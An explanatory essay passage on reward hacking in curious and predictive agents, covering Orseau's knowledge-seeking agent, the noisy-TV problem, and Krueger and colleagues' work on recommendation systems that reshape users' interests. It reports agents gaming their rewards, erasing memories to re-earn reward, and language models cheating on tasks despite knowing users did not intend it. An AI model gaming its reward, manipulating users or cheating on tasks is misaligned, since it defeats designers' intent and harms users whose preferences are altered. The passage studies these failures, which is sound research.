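Here ν is a possible world, w(ν) is the agent's confidence that it is in that world, and ν(e) is the probability of e in that world. The weights w represent the agent's uncertainty, and ν(e) represents the world's noise. An agent that seeks observations with a low ξ(e) can't tell uncertainty from noise. The 2013 agent is rewarded only for information about which world it is in.

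This removes the incentive to watch a noisy TV, or to toss a coin under a cup just to look at it. If the TV and the coin are equally random in every possible world, watching them doesn't help the agent learn which world is real. With eight equally likely worlds, the agent can gain at most 3 bits of information on average over its whole life, so it can't create an endless supply. Orseau says in the interview that knowledge can't be faked, because the agent already knows anything it could put into the world.

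Orseau also describes a trap in which every action leads to the same observation. An agent whose only goal was to predict its future perfectly might enter it, since the trap is a dark room. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids inescapable traps and learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take.

These results assume that the real world is on the agent's list of possible worlds. In the main case, the list contains every world that a computer program could simulate, including random ones, and simpler worlds start with higher probabilities. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that this design is far from practical. Even a nearly optimal version is only "limit computable", meaning a program could keep revising its answer until it was right, but nobody could tell when it had done so.

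A practical agent needs a shorter list of hypotheses, and noise can fool it again if the list leaves out the true one. Suppose the agent believes that a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, but the coin is fair. Its confidence will drift back and forth between the two hypotheses forever. Whenever it returns to even odds, the agent will again expect the next toss to be informative.

The agent's memory must also be secure. Orseau says an agent would generally have difficulty noticing changes to its own memory. If its reward depended on how much each observation changed its beliefs, erasing a memory could let it earn the same reward again, as in the relearning exploits.

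### Predictors that make the world easier to predict

The delusion box changes what the agent observes but not the world itself. A predictor can also lower its error by changing the world. If a news site judges its recommendation system by how accurately it predicts clicks, the system could improve its accuracy by learning more about its users, or by changing who uses the site and what they like. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when learning algorithms do the latter.

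In the simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers, A and B, at every step. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so 0 would be the best prediction for each if predictions didn't affect the numbers. But whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for A, B stops varying at the next step. Predicting 0 for both produces an average total squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for A adds about 0.25 to the error but removes the 1 that comes from B, so the total falls to about 1.25. The program can therefore reduce its error by making B constant, much as an agent can by staying in a dark room.

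Ordinary training reduces the error at the current step, so it did not lead the program to exploit the link. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Programs that happened to predict more than 0.5 for A had lower errors later, so they were more likely to be copied. With large populations, the programs often learned to exploit the link, even though the measure of error had not changed.

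Q-learning can cause the same problem as population-based training. In another test, a Q-learning agent could take a small loss now for a larger gain at the next step. Its objective gave future rewards no weight, yet in three of five runs it chose the loss 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so it credited each choice with the gain from the one before.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. With population-based training, the recommendation system became accurate sooner, but its users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. These extra changes appeared only in systems with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that only fairly good predictors learn to exploit their influence.

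The researchers built this influence into the simulation, so the results don't show how much real recommendation systems change people. Some research supports the assumption that exposure increases interest, as seeing a fake news story made people think it was more accurate. To test a real site, researchers could randomly assign users to two systems, one selected for accuracy over months and the other for accuracy on the next click. They could then use choices that neither system had influenced to compare how much the users' interests had changed.

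Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that if one program changed its environment, another would get the benefit. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

### The case for calling them reward hacking

*Countdown-Code* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting imperfections in the reward function without fulfilling the designer's intent. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) similarly compares a proxy, the reward the agent receives, with the true objective. This suggests testing whether the agent earns more of the proxy while achieving less of what the designer wanted.

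Many of the failures in machines pass this test, including those of the bicycle agent that rode in circles, the curious agents that stopped exploring once they could trigger noise, and the language models that collapsed when trained on their own majority votes.

An agent can hack its reward without breaking any rules. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, including the hallucinating agent, and describes systems that give people what they asked for but not what they wanted. By that standard, an agent watching a noisy TV is a typical reward hacker.

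### The case against

Krueger and colleagues call it a form of cheating when a recommendation system changes its users, because the system changes the task instead of solving it. An agent watching a noisy TV is still doing its original task, because its designer rewarded it for prediction errors and it found them there. Ring and Orseau similarly write that an agent that takes a shortcut "is just doing its job" from its own point of view.

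Recent work on language models often uses "reward hacking" for something closer to cheating. A post on the forum LessWrong, *confusion around the term reward hacking*, separates two meanings: training reinforces bad behaviour because a faulty reward function scores it highly, or a model cheats on a task it has been given. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also distinguishes exploiting a reward during training from exploiting a badly specified task after deployment.

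The noisy TV fits only the first meaning, because nobody has told the agent what the errors are for. Language models often do know what their reward is for. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which leading models hacked their reward in 0.7% of runs on general tasks and in over 30% on research engineering tasks. The models showed some awareness that users did not intend this. A curious agent in a maze does not know what its designer intended, so its behaviour is not evidence that it would disregard those intentions.

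Whether a failure counts as reward hacking also depends on what the designer wanted. A surprise-minimising agent that stands still in a maze has failed if its designer wanted it to explore, but the same objective would suit an agent meant to keep a machine steady.

A theory of brains doesn't include a designer. If brains only minimised prediction error, an animal that stayed in a dark room would be doing what the theory predicts. Real animals leave, which is evidence against the theory rather than a case of reward hacking.

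A gambler's attraction to uncertainty resembles reward hacking if survival is treated as the true objective. Natural selection favoured drives that helped animals survive, but at a slot machine this attraction no longer leads to useful knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because natural selection had no intentions for the gambler to violate. The slot machine's designers also found the weakness, not the gambler, and the machine does what they want.

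The distinction affects how a designer should respond. If an agent exploits a loophole, closing it may be enough. *Every Model Cheats* also cites a benchmark of 13 language models in which making the test environment more secure reduced exploits by 87.7%. If an agent tampers with its own measure of error, the designer has to protect the measure, for example by freezing the features. With a noisy TV, the designer has to reward something other than error, because the measurements are already correct and no designer can remove all the randomness from the world.
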